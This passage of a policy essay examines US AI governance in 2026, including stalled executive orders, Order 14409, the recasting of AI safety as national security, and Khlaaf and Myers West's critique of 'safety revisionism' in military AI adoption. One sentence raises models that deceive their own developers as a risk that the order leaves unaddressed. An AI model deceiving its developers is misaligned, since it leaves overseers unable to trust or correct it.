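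The events of 2026 confirm part of Kalish's argument. Trump delayed an order that made only voluntary requests of companies because he feared for the American lead, and then shortened the testing period. The administration also circulated a draft order that would have created a self-regulatory body for the most advanced developers. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that this order stalled too.

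But in June the government also forced two of the best American models off the market for more than two weeks, which hurt an American company in the middle of the supposed race. Supporters of the rivalry explanation can reply that the directive was also a way of competing, because it aimed to keep the models from foreigners. That may be so, but an explanation that fits both leaving companies alone and shutting down their products can't be tested unless its supporters can say in advance which to expect.

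A narrower version of Kalish's finding holds up better. Rivalry seems to determine which of the safety community's worries a government will act on. Officials could see what a hostile state would do with a model that breaks into banks, but they found it harder to see an adversary in a model that deceives its own developer. Order 14409 contains nothing about such deception.

### How safety became security

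Groups that disagree can cooperate for years on something that each understands differently. Sociologists call this a boundary object, and Tech Policy Press applied the term to AI safety in 2024. A model might satisfy California's SB 1047 because it refuses to help with weapons, but fail the standard in the White House's 2022 Blueprint because it treats Black patients worse. Another model might do the reverse. Supporters of each document could call their aim "safe AI" without noticing that they mean different things by it.

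Under Biden, this vagueness brought people together. "Safety" in Executive Order 14110 covered issues from civil rights to biosecurity. Even the chip controls, which were mostly about competition with China, could count as a safety measure because they limited who could build the most powerful systems.

Weapons evaluations were the most useful common ground for these groups. Suppose testers find that a model helps beginners make a pathogen. A catastrophic-risk researcher sees evidence that the developer should hold the model back, and a strategist sees a capability that terrorists or a hostile state could acquire. The developer learns which safeguards to build before its competitors face the same problem. All three can fund the test and use the result without discussing whether AI will end humanity. Stix and Maas had hoped for this kind of agreement between ethics and long-term researchers,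 but it formed between long-term researchers and the security establishment.

A test for discrimination has no such second audience. It can show who is harmed, but it doesn't point to a foreign enemy, which may be why the British and American institutes dropped their work on bias when they turned to security. Tests for loss of control had an uncertain place in that work for the same reason.

Safety researchers and intelligence agencies also interpret a model's success differently. A model that is very good at hacking alarms a safety researcher, but an intelligence agency has reasons both to fear it and to want it.

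### Did the alliance lower military standards?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute think the security establishment got something worse than it had before. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), they accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", or keeping the respected terms of safety engineering while removing their meaning.

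Their starting point is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed methods for analysing the risks of nuclear power. In his division of labour, engineers measure a risk and society decides, through its democratic institutions, how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Such a limit gives engineers a number to work toward. One widely used scale limits how often a safety mechanism may fail when needed, from one time in ten at the lowest level to one in 10,000 at the highest.

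AI companies, by contrast, have promised that their models will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or defining catastrophe. Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar complaint about the "safety case". In engineering, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. AI companies use the same term for claims about a general-purpose model, regardless of how it is used.

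Khlaaf and Myers West fear that the military will accept such claims as proof that a system is fit for war. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was meant to work out how to evaluate these models for defence, chose general capability tests and was replaced by a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". A model that does well on puzzles may still mistranslate an intercepted conversation in Arabic, and commanders may use the translation to choose a target. Khlaaf and Myers West blame the race with China and talk of existential risk for making this haste seem reasonable. They cite articles written jointly by people from the two camps, including one by Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, and another by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Eric Schmidt.

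The engineering argument is strong. A capability evaluation can help a developer decide whether to release a model, but it can't show whether a military targeting system works, and using it for that purpose is a dangerous mistake. The argument about blame is weaker. Khlaaf and Myers West show that new vocabulary spread while the military was adopting AI quickly, but not that the Pentagon relaxed its standards because safety groups wanted it to. No safety group would have written the Pentagon's line about imperfect alignment. Khlaaf and Myers West also treated dangerous capabilities as speculative, which looks less justified since Mythos.

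Their alternative would not solve every problem either. A public chatbot has no single use, so nobody can certify it for one. Someone still has to decide whether to release it, and general tests are the best evidence available for that decision.

Defenders of the alliance can point out that the Trump administration dropped Biden's reporting duty and the search for algorithmic discrimination but kept the testing centre, whose staff could say they worked on cyber attacks and weapons. When it returned to the subject in June 2026, it did so in terms of those threats. Safety researchers who had refused on principle to work with the security establishment would probably have had no federal testing to influence.

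That is a good case for the alliance in Washington, but it doesn't rule out other routes elsewhere. California and the EU both imposed compulsory duties on developers in the name of public safety, whereas the federal framework is voluntary. Public opinion may offer another route. A Future of Life Institute poll in May found that 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release and 87 percent wanted it to be able to block dangerous ones. The Institute campaigns for such rules, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Kahn attributes the wider unease among Trump's voters to jobs, children and religion, which neither the strategists nor the catastrophic-risk researchers had made central.

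The alliance also had drawbacks. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the June order as a step in the right direction, but he called the discretion it gives the director of the NSA a "dangerous precedent" that could let the government punish companies it is quarrelling with. The law firm McDermott warned in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* that the voluntary framework might become a standard of care, so a company that stayed out could look negligent in court if its model did harm. Khlaaf and Myers West had objected to technologists deciding how much risk the public should bear, whereas under Order 14409 an intelligence chief decides which models are dangerous enough to matter.
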